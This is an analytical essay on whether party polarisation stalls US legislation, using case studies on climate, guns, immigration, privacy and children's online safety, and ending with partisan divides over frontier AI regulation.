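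Environmental protection once had support from both parties. Congress passed the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act in the 1960s and 1970s, and a Republican president, Richard Nixon, created the EPA. Martín Vilató writes in *The Effect of Party Polarization on Environmental Policy* (2022) that this bipartisan support broke down in the 1980s, and cites research that found even the pretence of bipartisanship ended in the Congress of 1995–96. Voters have also divided over climate change. In surveys since 2007, a growing share of Democrats have called it a top priority, while Republicans have consistently ranked it last among 13 public problems.

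The main attempt at a federal climate law was the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, which would have capped emissions and let firms trade permits under the cap. It aimed to cut emissions to 17 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83 per cent below by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. The House passed it on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists 211 Democrats and eight Republicans in favour, and 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans against.

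The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 7 July, the last action listed in LegiScan's *American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009* (2009). The Senate never voted on it. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on a climate bill because he did not have 60 votes.

If senators had split in the same proportions as House members when the Democratic coalition held 60 seats, about 50 Democrats and two Republicans would have supported the bill. That would have been enough to pass it, but about eight votes short of the 60 needed to end debate.

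The 60-vote threshold therefore blocked the bill, but some of the missing votes were Democratic. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* attributes the 44 Democratic no votes in the House largely to worries about farming and about states in the South and Midwest that relied on coal. Most of the eight Republican supporters came from coastal states. *When Climate Hits Home*, a preprint on campaign promises and legislative activity, similarly reports that Democrats are less likely to advocate for the environment if many of their constituents work in carbon-intensive industries.

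Regional interests explain the Democratic defections better than the Republican vote. Republicans represented many kinds of district in 2009, yet 95 per cent of those voting opposed the bill. Party division mattered because it left the sponsors with almost no Republicans to replace the Democrats they lost. If the parties had overlapped more, Republicans from coastal or windy states might have made up for Democrats from coal states.

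Cost was another obstacle, because a cap makes fossil energy more expensive and the House voted on this one during a severe recession. Coal regions would have paid early, while most of the benefit would have come later and gone partly to people in other countries. Supporters argued that the bill and the economic stimulus together would create nearly two million jobs.

Industry lobbying is harder to treat as a separate cause, because it may have helped to divide the parties. Lueck, Ramos Pastrana and Torrens (2021) built a model of how environmental polarisation could grow out of initial agreement. In the model, new interest groups each join one of the parties, and the result depends on how those groups behave and on who was in each party at the start. If coal companies support one party and environmental groups the other, their influence will show up in the votes as party division.

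Climate policy was also partly stuck before the parties had fully divided over it. In 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or would bind rich countries but not developing ones. Opposition to expensive limits was common in both parties at the time. Polarisation later removed one way to end a deadlock that already existed.

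Congress eventually passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, without any Republican votes. The bill went through reconciliation, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where it passed 51 to 50, with Vice-President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. The House passed it 220 to 207. The Act included roughly $375 billion for climate measures (The Washington Times, 2022). It followed more than a year of talks to win over one Democrat, Joe Manchin of West Virginia.

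Reconciliation also shaped the law's content. The Act had no cap on emissions, which would have been hard to fit under the budget rules. It created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy and efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). An AP report carried by Fortune (2022) called the whole package "but a shadow" of the Democrats' earlier plan. Because no Republicans voted for the Act, the deciding vote belonged to a Democratic senator from a coal state, so the regional interests that had weakened the 2009 bill mattered again.

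In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to repeal part of the law, again by 51 votes to 50 in the Senate. They ended three tax credits for electric vehicles and changed the support for clean electricity and fuel. According to the Tax Foundation, homeowners lost their credits for solar panels and efficiency improvements after 2025, and the credit for efficient new homes ended in June 2026. Some technologies, including geothermal and nuclear power, kept their support. The Tax Foundation defends the repeal of the vehicle credits on cost grounds, arguing that most recipients would have bought an electric car anyway. But when one party can pass a law alone, the other can later undo it the same way, and federal climate policy has reversed as well as stalled.

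### Climate bills in the states

Martín Vilató's study tests whether this mixture of stalling and reversal is general. He analysed about 1,270 climate-related bills from state legislatures between 2009 and 2018. To place each bill on a scale from hostile to favourable to climate action, he used Wordfish, a method that infers positions from how often words occur. It assumes that the expected number of times word j appears in bill i is

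λ_ij = exp(α_i + ψ_j + β_j·θ_i)

Here α allows for the length of the bill and ψ for how common the word is, while θ is the bill's position and β measures how strongly the word indicates a position. If β were 0.5 for "carbon tax", a bill at +1 would use the term about 2.7 times as often as an equally long bill at −1. As a check, Martín Vilató confirmed that bills with more conservative sponsors scored lower.

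Polarisation alone had no significant effect on what state legislators proposed or on whether a bill became law. It seemed to matter when the gap between the parties was less than 5 per cent of a chamber's seats. In chambers that Democrats held narrowly, an increase in polarisation from the level of Rhode Island, the least polarised state, to that of California, the most, made proposals half a standard deviation less favourable to climate action. Polarisation made little difference where the majority was large, as in California, where Democrats are ideologically far from Republicans but don't need their votes.

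The evidence on enactment is weaker. Martín Vilató calculates that in a state with average polarisation, the loss of a comfortable majority was associated with a 15 per cent drop in the chance that an environmental bill passed. But the part of the drop that depends on polarisation is statistically significant in only two of his four estimates. He also concludes that polarisation reduces the number of climate bills, though his main tests concern the content of proposals and the chance of enactment, not the number of bills.

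He also found reversals. When Republicans took over a chamber, their proposals moved further from the previous majority's if the chamber was more polarised and the earlier proposals had been strongly environmentalist. The estimates for Democratic takeovers are in the opposite direction, as expected, but are less consistent.

Something else in a state, such as a change in its economy, might affect both polarisation and climate policy. To reduce that problem, he used only the part of each state's polarisation that followed the trend in Congress. This works if a state's sensitivity to the national trend is unrelated to other influences on its climate bills, which is plausible but hard to verify. Party control never changed in about half the states during the period, so they provide little evidence about its effect. The study is unpublished and covers legislatures that mostly lack the US Senate's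 60-vote rule. Still, its results are consistent with Jones's and Kousser's findings that the effect of division depends on whether a party can pass bills by itself.

### Guns

In 1993 Congress passed the Brady Act, which requires licensed dealers to check the backgrounds of gun buyers. The Senate approved it by 63 votes to 36, with support from both parties. By 2004 the parties were much further apart. That year the Senate voted 53 to 46 to require checks on sales at gun shows. According to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 25*, Democrats voted 44 to 3 in favour and Republicans 43 to 8 against. The change never took effect because the Senate later rejected the bill that contained it.

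Congress returned to the subject after a gunman killed 20 children and six educators at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012. Manchin and the Republican Pat Toomey proposed background checks for commercial sales, including those at gun shows, but not for sales between friends and neighbours. The proposal made other concessions to gun owners, and the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun-rights lobby, first called it a "positive development", as Mother Jones' *Meet the 45 Senators Who Blocked Background Checks* reports. The NRA later opposed it strongly.

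On 17 April 2013 senators voted 54 to 46 in favour of the proposal. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97* shows that only four Republicans supported it and five Democrats opposed it. One of the five, Reid, backed the measure but changed his vote so that he could bring it up again, according to Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013). Counting him, the proposal had 55 supporters, five short of the 60 it needed.

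The 60-vote threshold blocked both tighter and looser gun rules that day. The U.S. Senate's record lists five gun proposals that won a majority and failed. Besides the background checks, they included a measure against gun trafficking, which got 58 votes, and one to let people carry concealed guns in states other than their own, which got 57. In the pivot model, this pattern corresponds to a status quo inside the gridlock interval, because some changes in each direction had majority support but fell short of 60 votes.

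More than 90 per cent of Americans supported checks on all gun buyers, according to WHYY's *Toomey background check amendment fails in Senate*, so public opinion was not the obstacle. But a poll counts people who barely care about an issue the same as those who will vote on it. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 voters in a state support the measure and 100 oppose it. If 2 per cent of the supporters and 30 per cent of the opponents would abandon a senator over this one vote, she would lose 30 votes by supporting the measure and only 18 by opposing it.

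An organised minority can use that advantage in either party. The four Democrats who really opposed the amendment came from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, all largely rural states. Regional interests and how strongly gun owners felt probably explain their votes better than party does. Even if all four had changed their minds, the sponsors would have had only 59 votes. They also needed at least one of the 41 Republicans who voted no, and Republican senators had to worry about gun-rights voters in their primaries. When the sponsors tried again in 2015, after more shootings, the NRA emailed its members asking them to contact their senators, The Durango Herald reported. The proposal lost 48 to 50.

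Gun laws were hard to pass even before the parties divided on the issue, but Congress still passed them. It loosened federal gun law in 1986 and tightened it in 1993 and 1994. The Brady Act passed six years after it was first introduced. The next major federal tightening came only in 2022, and the long gap fits the claim that party division slowed gun legislation further.

Another school shooting ended the gap. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. A month later the Senate passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act by 65 votes to 33, and the House passed it by 234 to 193. The Act extended checks on buyers under 21 to juvenile records, made gun trafficking a specific federal crime, and funded mental health care, school safety and state programmes to take guns from dangerous people. It clarified which sellers need a licence, and so must run checks, but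 did not require checks on all commercial sales.

The shooting alone cannot explain the result, because Newtown had produced no law. The 2022 bill was narrower, and its trafficking provisions resembled the measure that had fallen two votes short in 2013. Its Republican supporters in the Senate also faced unusually little electoral pressure. Of the 15 who voted yes, four were about to retire and only two were running for re-election that November. The bill passed despite the NRA's opposition, so the group's influence had limits when senators faced less risk from voters. This supports the idea that electoral pressure, as well as conviction, had kept Republicans from voting for earlier bills.

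### Immigration

Both parties were divided internally over immigration before they were clearly divided from each other. In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a law that gave legal status to about 2.7 million people. In 2007 George W. Bush supported a bill that combined legal status with stricter enforcement, but it got only 46 of the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. Twelve Republicans voted to end debate and 15 Democrats voted against, so reform had already stalled while both parties were split internally.

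By 2013 the Democrats were united, and all of them in the Senate voted for a bill that offered a path to citizenship to an estimated 11 million people living in the country without permission. It passed by 68 votes to 32, with 14 Republicans in favour (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 168*). Leading Republicans thought their party needed to improve its standing with Hispanic voters, according to Parker and Martin's *Senate, 68 to 32, Passes Overhaul for Immigration* (2013). Support also grew after two Republicans, Bob Corker and John Hoeven, negotiated tougher border measures (Roll Call, *Immigration Overhaul Passes Senate*, 2013).

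Many opponents wanted enforcement to come before legal status. John Thune proposed withholding provisional status until the government had built 350 miles of double-layered fencing, but his proposal failed by 39 votes to 54. The Senate also voted 57 to 43 to set aside an amendment from Charles Grassley that would have required six months of effective border control first. These were disagreements about policy, and the Corker–Hoeven additions only partly addressed them.

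The bill then went to the House, where Speaker John Boehner had repeatedly said he would not bring it to a vote, according to Mother Jones' *Here Are the 14 Republicans Who Voted for Immigration Reform* (2013). His party's leaders preferred narrower bills without a path to citizenship. The bill had already overcome the filibuster, so the majority party blocked it through its control of the House agenda. At full attendance, the bill needed about 17 Republican votes in addition to those of the 201 Democrats. It may well have had them, but nobody can be sure, because a 2014 discharge petition did not collect 218 signatures and the House never voted.

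Industry lobbying and cost explain little of this failure. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, supported the bill, and so did the main federation of trade unions. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would reduce the deficit. Opposition from an intense minority within the Republican Party explains the failure better. In June 2014 Eric Cantor, the second-ranking House Republican, lost his primary to a challenger who accused him of supporting an amnesty. House members also answer to smaller electorates than senators do. A Republican leader could gain from winning Hispanic voters nationally, but many House Republicans represented districts where few Hispanic voters lived.

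In October 2023, Republicans refused to support aid to Ukraine unless Congress paired it with border reforms, according to the Democratic negotiator's speech in the Congressional Record. That is one side's account, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Border bill fails as Republicans fight Democrats* also reports that Republicans had pushed for the pairing. James Lankford of Oklahoma led the negotiations for the Republicans. After four months, the negotiators produced a $118 billion package that would have made it harder to claim asylum at the Mexican border. It offered no path to citizenship like the one in the 2013 bill.

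Donald Trump, soon to be the Republican nominee for president, opposed the deal, writing that only "a fool, or a Radical Left Democrat" would vote for it, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Border Bill Fails in Senate* (2024). Republicans began denouncing the deal before the negotiators released the text. On 7 February 2024 the motion to begin debate failed by 49 votes to 50. The Senate Press Gallery's *Wednesday, February 7, 2024* (2024) lists Lankford and three other Republicans as supporters. Chuck Schumer switched his vote to no for the same procedural reason as Reid in 2013, so the package had 50 supporters, ten short of the 60 it needed.

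The Christian Science Monitor concludes that Republicans backtracked to keep an issue for the election campaign. WOLA's *Weekly U.S.-Mexico Border Update* (2024) reports that Republicans also objected that the restrictions did not go far enough, while some Democrats feared harm to migrants. Bernie Sanders voted no over military aid to Israel, according to The Hill's *Senate Republicans block bipartisan border security deal*. The timing favours the electoral explanation, because some of the criticism came before the text was released and so could not rest on a full reading of it. Some details had leaked, however, and Republicans could reasonably have expected a better deal if Trump won.

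A second vote helps distinguish between these explanations. In May, Schumer brought back the border provisions without the foreign aid, which Congress had passed separately in April. If the aid had been the main obstacle, the border bill should have gained votes. Instead, it failed 43 to 50, and its Republican support fell from four senators to one, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Thursday, May 23, 2024* (2024). Lankford and the independent Kyrsten Sinema, who had both helped write the deal, voted against it. The election was then less than six months away, and their votes suggest they no longer saw the bill as a serious attempt to pass a law.

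Before the February vote, Lankford told the Senate that Congress had passed nothing to change border security in three decades, according to New Ulm Journal's *Senate Republicans block bipartisan border package* (2024). Congress did authorise 700 miles of fencing in 2006, but his claim is close to the truth for the rules on asylum and legal status. Presidents have made some changes without Congress. Joe Biden restricted asylum by proclamation in June 2024, and Trump went further when he returned to office.

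Congress passed new enforcement measures once Republicans controlled it. In January 2025 it passed the Laken Riley Act, which requires the government to detain unauthorised immigrants accused of theft and some other crimes. Twelve Democratic senators voted for it, giving it enough votes to overcome a filibuster. The reconciliation law of July 2025, which needed no Democratic votes, provided roughly $170 billion for the border and immigration enforcement. The millions of long-term residents whom the 2013 bill would have covered still have no path to citizenship.

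### Comparing the votes

The table shows how each party voted on the main measures and gives the party gap that Jones used, in percentage points. Independents count with the Democrats.

| Vote | Result | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun-show checks, Senate, 2004 | 53–46 | 94% | 16% | 78 | The Senate rejected the whole bill |
| Climate bill, House, 2009 | 219–212 | 83% | 5% | 78 | No vote in the Senate |
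| Background checks, Senate, 2013 | 54–46 | 91% | 9% | 82 | Short of 60 |
| Immigration bill, Senate, 2013 | 68–32 | 100% | 30% | 70 | No vote in the House |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, Senate, 2022 | 65–33 | 100% | 31% | 69 | Became law |
| Inflation Reduction Act, Senate, 2022 | 51–50 | 100% | 0% | 100 | Became law |
| Border package, Senate, February 2024 | 49–50 | 88% | 8% | 80 | Short of 60 |

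The Inflation Reduction Act had the widest possible gap between the parties' votes and still passed, because reconciliation removed the need for Republican support. The 2013 immigration bill and the 2022 gun law divided the Senate to almost the same degree, but House leaders held a vote only on the gun law. Whether a divisive bill passes therefore depends heavily on which votes it needs and who controls the agenda.

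On all three issues, party division made defections more damaging. Sponsors lost some votes in their own party for regional or electoral reasons and found few replacements in the other party. Most of what later became law was narrower than the failed proposal or took a different form. Congress passed subsidies instead of a cap on emissions, and the gun law left out expanded background checks. On immigration, Congress funded enforcement but did not address legal status.

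These histories cannot show how often division stops a bill, because they concern issues known for having stalled. If Congress failed to act on 60 of 100 issues that divide the parties and 60 of 100 that do not, division would make no difference to the failure rate. Yet anyone who picked three of the 60 divisive failures would find angry party-line votes and blocked bills in each. Testing whether division matters also requires looking at divisive issues on which Congress acted and at issues that stalled even though the parties agreed.

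## Issues that break the pattern

Climate, guns and immigration stalled while the parties were far apart, as the claim predicts. But other issues stalled even though the parties largely agreed, and several major laws passed with no Senate votes from the opposing party. This table sorts some well-known cases by how far apart the parties were and whether Congress passed a law.

| | Stalled | Passed |
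|---|---|---|
| **Little party division** | Data privacy; Kids Online Safety Act | Patriot Act (2001); TikTok sale law (2024) |
| **Deep party division** | Emissions cap (2009–10); gun background checks (2013); legal status for immigrants (2013) | Affordable Care Act (2010); tax laws of 2017 and 2025 |

Jones's equation, which he fitted to bills from 1975 to 1998, predicts the exceptions poorly. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, with one Democrat and two Republicans against. The party gap was about two points, for which the equation gives a 5 per cent chance of failure, but the bill is still not law. For the 2017 tax law, which no Democrat supported, the equation gives a 74 per cent chance of failure, yet it was signed seven weeks after it was introduced.

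The equation has no term for reconciliation, the procedure Congress used to pass the tax law. Jones's data also could not have shown the other danger, because he left out bills without a recorded vote in both chambers.

### Data privacy

The United States has no general federal law on what companies may do with personal data. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill to create one, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have limited what data companies could collect and let people see and delete their data. It would also have overridden most state privacy laws and, after a delay, allowed individuals to sue over some violations.

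Those last two provisions were a bargain. Republicans and many businesses wanted a single national standard, while Democrats wanted people to be able to enforce their rights without waiting for a regulator. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from a think tank that favours light regulation, lists pre-emption and liability among the issues that sank privacy bills despite bipartisan support.

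Both votes against the bill came from California Democrats. California already had a strong privacy law, which its voters had reinforced in 2020. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, said that the federal bill did not guarantee the same protections, and the House never voted on it. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak and did not take it up.

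The pivot model fits this case poorly because it assumes a single status quo. On the earlier line from 0 (the strictest rules) to 100 (none), suppose one state has a law at 30 and another has no law, which puts it at 100. A federal bill at 45 would replace both. Two Democrats, one from each state, who both want a policy at 25 would disagree about the bill, because it would move policy 55 points closer to 25 in the unregulated state and 15 points further away in the other. The sponsors could let states keep stricter laws, but businesses that wanted one national standard would then have less reason to support the bill.

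The right to sue causes a similar problem. Illinois lets people claim $1,000 to $5,000 per violation from companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. Business groups therefore fight hard against including this right, while consumer groups see little value in a law without it.

The next attempt failed because the other party's leaders opposed it. In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, agreed on the American Privacy Rights Act, a compromise that again pre-empted state laws but let individuals sue. House Republican leaders objected, particularly to the right to sue. Civil-rights groups objected too, after a new draft dropped the protections against discrimination. In June, minutes before the committee was due to consider the bill, it cancelled the meeting.

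The low party gap on privacy overstates how much the parties agreed. The 53 to 2 committee vote was on a whole package, and the parties leaned in opposite directions on its separate parts, so privacy was arguably a partisan issue all along. But negotiators had still found a package that nearly every committee member could vote for. The people who stopped it in 2022 belonged to the same party as half of its sponsors, so distance between the parties doesn't explain that failure. Cox and McCubbins's account, in which leaders keep a bill off the floor when it splits their own party, explains it better.

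Party division has grown since. In April 2026 Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would broadly override state privacy laws and give individuals no right to sue. Regulators would have to give a company at least 45 days to correct a violation before taking action, according to Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act*. At a hearing in June the Democrat Jan Schakowsky said the parties had worked together on privacy until then, but that Democrats "have really not been included" this time (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing on SECURE Data*). On this issue the stalemate came before the sharper party division, which is the reverse of the order the claim requires.

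R Street Institute concludes that narrow bills have a better chance than comprehensive ones. In July 2026, a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 to advance a bill limited to health data that existing medical privacy law does not cover, according to Mondaq's *HIPRA Advances Out Of Senate HELP Committee*. The vote is encouraging for the bill's sponsors, but the 2022 bill also left committee almost unanimously.

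### Children's online safety

After the Senate's vote in 2024, House Republican leaders raised concerns about free speech and did not bring the Kids Online Safety Act to the floor. Its sponsors, Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, reintroduced it in the next Congress. It gained 75 cosponsors, 15 more senators than cloture requires (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*).

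The House has since passed its own version, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act. It approved the bill by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, under a fast-track procedure that required a two-thirds majority. About 84 per cent of voting Republicans and 55 per cent of voting Democrats supported it. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, reports that the committee had only narrowly approved an earlier text in March. Its Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then negotiated a new one. They dropped a provision that would have overridden state laws with stronger protections for children, and they made it harder for a platform to claim that it didn't know a user was a child.

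They did not restore the "duty of care", which Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identified as the main dispute on the morning of the vote. The Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care, when they design features, to prevent or reduce harms such as sexual exploitation, eating disorders and compulsive use. The House bill would require platforms to have reasonable policies and procedures to address a shorter list of harms. A platform with such policies and procedures might therefore satisfy the House bill even if one of its features remained harmful.

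SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill* reports that Blumenthal called the House version "dead in the Senate", although Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was open to negotiation. Cruz's committee approved the Senate version by voice vote on 5 August. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican, blocked it, arguing that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

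Paul could stop only the shortcut. The Senate's leaders could still schedule an ordinary vote, but that takes floor time, and even if the bill passed, the Senate would still disagree with the House. The bill fits Binder's finding that differences between the chambers produce deadlock separately from polarisation. If the two chambers do not agree on a text by 3 January 2027, both versions die and their sponsors must start again.

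Industry pressure has played a part, but it is hard to say how large. NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, opposed the House bill on privacy and free speech grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, which do not run platforms, raised similar objections. Bernard suggests that Guthrie and Pallone may have sought a joint text partly to withstand lobbying by the large companies. The bill has also become part of a larger negotiation. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reports that in June the Trump administration offered to help pass it in return for a federal override of state AI laws.

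Committee jurisdiction is another obstacle, because chairs guard the subjects that give them influence. Lau and colleagues mention that incoming House committee leaders recently lobbied against a proposed select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. The House and Senate committees that handle children's safety have each spent years on their own text, and either would have to give up much of that work to accept the other's.

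Policy has moved a little without Congress. In August 2026 state attorneys general announced a settlement in which Meta would pay up to about $17 billion and change how Facebook and Instagram treat minors, if a court approves it. On 3 November, 45 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass the Senate bill, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. A change of majority may not be enough to pass it. Grande (2026), in *How A Dem-Led Congress Could Shape AI, Kids' Privacy Rules*, expects Democrats to press for limits on the use of children's data but notes that long-standing obstacles could defeat the most ambitious bills.

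### Laws that one party passed alone

The Affordable Care Act passed because the Democratic coalition briefly had 60 senators, from late September 2009 until early February 2010. It lost the 60th seat after Scott Brown, a Republican, won a special election in Massachusetts. By then the Senate had passed its bill, but the House had passed a different one, and any compromise between them would have needed 60 Senate votes again.

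The Democrats solved this by using two bills. In March 2010 the House passed the Senate's bill unchanged by 219 votes to 212, with every Republican opposed. Congress then made the changes that House Democrats wanted in a separate reconciliation bill. If the Massachusetts election had come three months earlier, the Act might well have failed, even though the parties would have been no further apart.

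The tax laws of 2017 and 2025 relied on reconciliation from the start. The 2017 law cut the main corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and passed the Senate by 51 votes to 48. The 2025 law, which made most of the 2017 cuts for individuals permanent, passed the Senate by 51 to 50. No Democrat in either chamber voted for either law.

Congress can use reconciliation for only some policies, though. In 2021 the parliamentarian, the official who advises the Senate on its rules, concluded that Democrats could not use it to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour or to give legal status to millions of immigrants. Both measures would have affected the budget, but she judged that effect minor compared with the change in policy.

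A reconciliation bill also may not increase deficits beyond the period that the budget plan covers, usually ten years, unless 60 senators waive the rule. Republicans therefore set most of the 2017 law's tax cuts for individuals to expire after 2025. The expiry date made the next law easier to pass, because most households' taxes would have risen in January 2026 if Congress had done nothing. In the pivot model's terms, the status quo would have changed without a new law. To make the cuts permanent in 2025, Senate Republicans used an accounting method that treated their extension as adding nothing to deficits.

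The majority also has to stay almost completely united. In July 2017 Republicans tried to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act through reconciliation, but failed by 49 votes to 51 because three of their own senators voted no. The Democrats' climate law of 2022 needed the vote of every senator in their caucus. A party that controls both chambers and the presidency can change taxes and spending despite deep division between the parties, provided its own members agree.

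### Must-pass bills and low attention

Congress can also pass a measure by attaching it to a must-pass bill. The House voted 352 to 65 in March 2024 to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, but the bill stalled in the Senate. In April the House attached a revised version, with more time for a sale, to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate passed the whole package by 79 votes to 18. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 members of both parties were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill.

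This route has even worked for climate policy. In December 2020 Congress ordered an 85 per cent cut over 15 years in hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Trump signed the measure as part of a package of more than 5,000 pages that funded the government and provided pandemic relief. Few voters heard about it. It also didn't face the industrial opposition that the emissions cap did, because manufacturers who had developed substitutes supported it.

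In a 2021 essay, *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias called this sort of lawmaking "Secret Congress". They argue that the two parties can still strike deals on subjects that stay out of the headlines. That fits Lee's finding that the parties divide more when a president takes a position, since doing so draws attention to a bill.

But an issue may be quiet because hardly anyone objects to it, in which case low attention and easy passage have the same cause. Binder also found that from 1947 to 2012 Congress and the president failed to act on about 54 per cent of the issues that the *New York Times* mentioned in only one editorial during a Congress, compared with about 43 per cent of those it mentioned five times or more. The margins of error overlap, and most of that period came before the present level of polarisation. Even so, low attention doesn't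 guarantee that a measure will pass. Binder thinks that many of the neglected issues had few champions in Congress. Low attention probably helps most when a measure already has organised supporters and can be attached to a larger bill, as the hydrofluorocarbon measure was.

### Crises

The Congress of 2001–02 allows a comparison of crisis measures with ordinary ones. Congress and the president resolved all eight salient issues that arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and acted on seven of the eight less prominent issues connected with the attacks. They deadlocked on just under half of the other 27 salient issues. Binder puts the deadlock rate across all 35 salient issues at 34 per cent, which implies about 12 failures.

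If the eight crisis issues had been as likely to fail as the others, the chance of resolving all of them would have been (15/27)⁸, or about 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the eight were independent, but they all arose from one event. Still, the contrast is striking because the same lawmakers handled both groups of issues. Any unity the attacks created did not extend to the rest of the agenda. For most of that Congress, Democrats controlled the Senate while Republicans held the House and the presidency.

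Obstacles to legislation can remain even in a crisis. In September 2008, during the banking collapse, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue by 228 votes to 205. Share prices fell sharply that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Many Republicans voted against their own president both times. A crisis seems most likely to produce legislation when it makes inaction immediately harmful to both parties and when leaders have a measure ready.

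### Australia's carbon price

In Australia a bill needs a simple majority in each of two chambers. No president can veto it, and a Senate majority can end debate. Because there are fewer ways to block a bill than in the US, a deep division between the parties can have a different result.

Australia's parties had come close to agreement on emissions trading. In late 2009 the Labor government negotiated a scheme with the leader of the conservative opposition, Malcolm Turnbull. His party then replaced him, by a single vote, with Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme. The Senate rejected it the next day by 41 votes to 33. The five Greens voted against it because they thought it too weak, and it would have passed with their support. Even here, the first result was a standstill, partly because those who wanted action disagreed with each other.

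After the 2010 election Labor governed with the help of the Greens and several independents. Parliament passed a carbon price in 2011, by 74 votes to 72 in the lower house and 36 to 32 in the Senate. In July 2012 several hundred large emitters began paying A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Abbott made repeal a central promise of his 2013 campaign and won. The Senate blocked repeal until newly elected members took their seats in July 2014, then voted for it by 39 to 32.

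If a simple majority were enough to pass laws in the earlier example of a polarised legislature, policy would move to 35 while the median was there, and to 72 after an election moved the median to the other party. Something similar happened in Australia, where firms paid the carbon price for two years before it was repealed. The remaining veto in the Senate still delayed the repeal by several months and saved the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public investment fund that Labor had created alongside the carbon price and Abbott wanted to abolish.

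Australia also has stricter party discipline than the United States and an economy that depends more on coal, so its history alone cannot isolate the effect of vetoes. But the American climate law of 2022 also passed by simple majority and was later partly repealed.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Party division is neither necessary nor sufficient for policy stagnation. The privacy bill of 2022 and the Kids Online Safety Act stalled even though the parties broadly agreed on the issues. If every such failure were attributed to a hidden party dispute, no case could count against the claim that division is necessary. The Affordable Care Act and the two tax laws passed despite party division.

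Polarisation can still be a cause of stagnation even if it doesn't always lead to stagnation and stagnation also happens without it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made this point in 1965 with the example of a house fire. A short circuit does not start a fire by itself, and fires also start in other ways. But a short circuit next to flammable material, in a house without a sprinkler, is enough to cause a fire, and the other conditions would have done no harm without the short circuit.

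Deep party division is enough to stop a bill when the bill needs votes from both parties, does not qualify for reconciliation, cannot be attached to a larger bill and is not backed by the pressure of a crisis. The emissions cap of 2009 met all of these conditions, and with less division it might have passed under the same Senate rules. The privacy bill of 2022 had a different problem. It threatened California's law, and more agreement between the parties would not have removed that threat or made Pelosi schedule a vote.

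## How far frontier AI regulation divides the parties

Frontier AI regulation divides members of Congress much more than it divides voters. Most voters in both parties want safety to come before innovation, but their representatives have begun to take sides by party. Each party is also split internally. The AI industry's donors disagree about regulation too, and they fund candidates in both parties.

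### Voters

Americans strongly support regulating AI in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of more than 14,000 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7, and support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. People on the left and the right supported regulation about equally, but that result combines all seven countries, so it could hide a gap between American Democrats and Republicans.

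*Trump and AI* (2026) reports a September online poll of 1,007 likely US voters. When asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", most people in both parties chose safety over innovation. The same voters disagreed far more about Trump.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is the priority in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |
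| Approve of Trump's handling of his job | 4% | 77% | 73 |

The seven-point gap could be due to chance, because the margin of error was 4 points for the whole sample and larger for each party's voters. About half as many Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy as approved of Trump himself, and 42 per cent were unsure about the policy.

National polls usually show a gap of more than 50 points between Democrats and Republicans on whether gun laws should be stricter. Voters seem much less divided over AI safety, though the comparison is rough because the poll questions differ. Agreement among voters may not help a bill much, since the background checks that failed in the Senate in 2013 were also popular.

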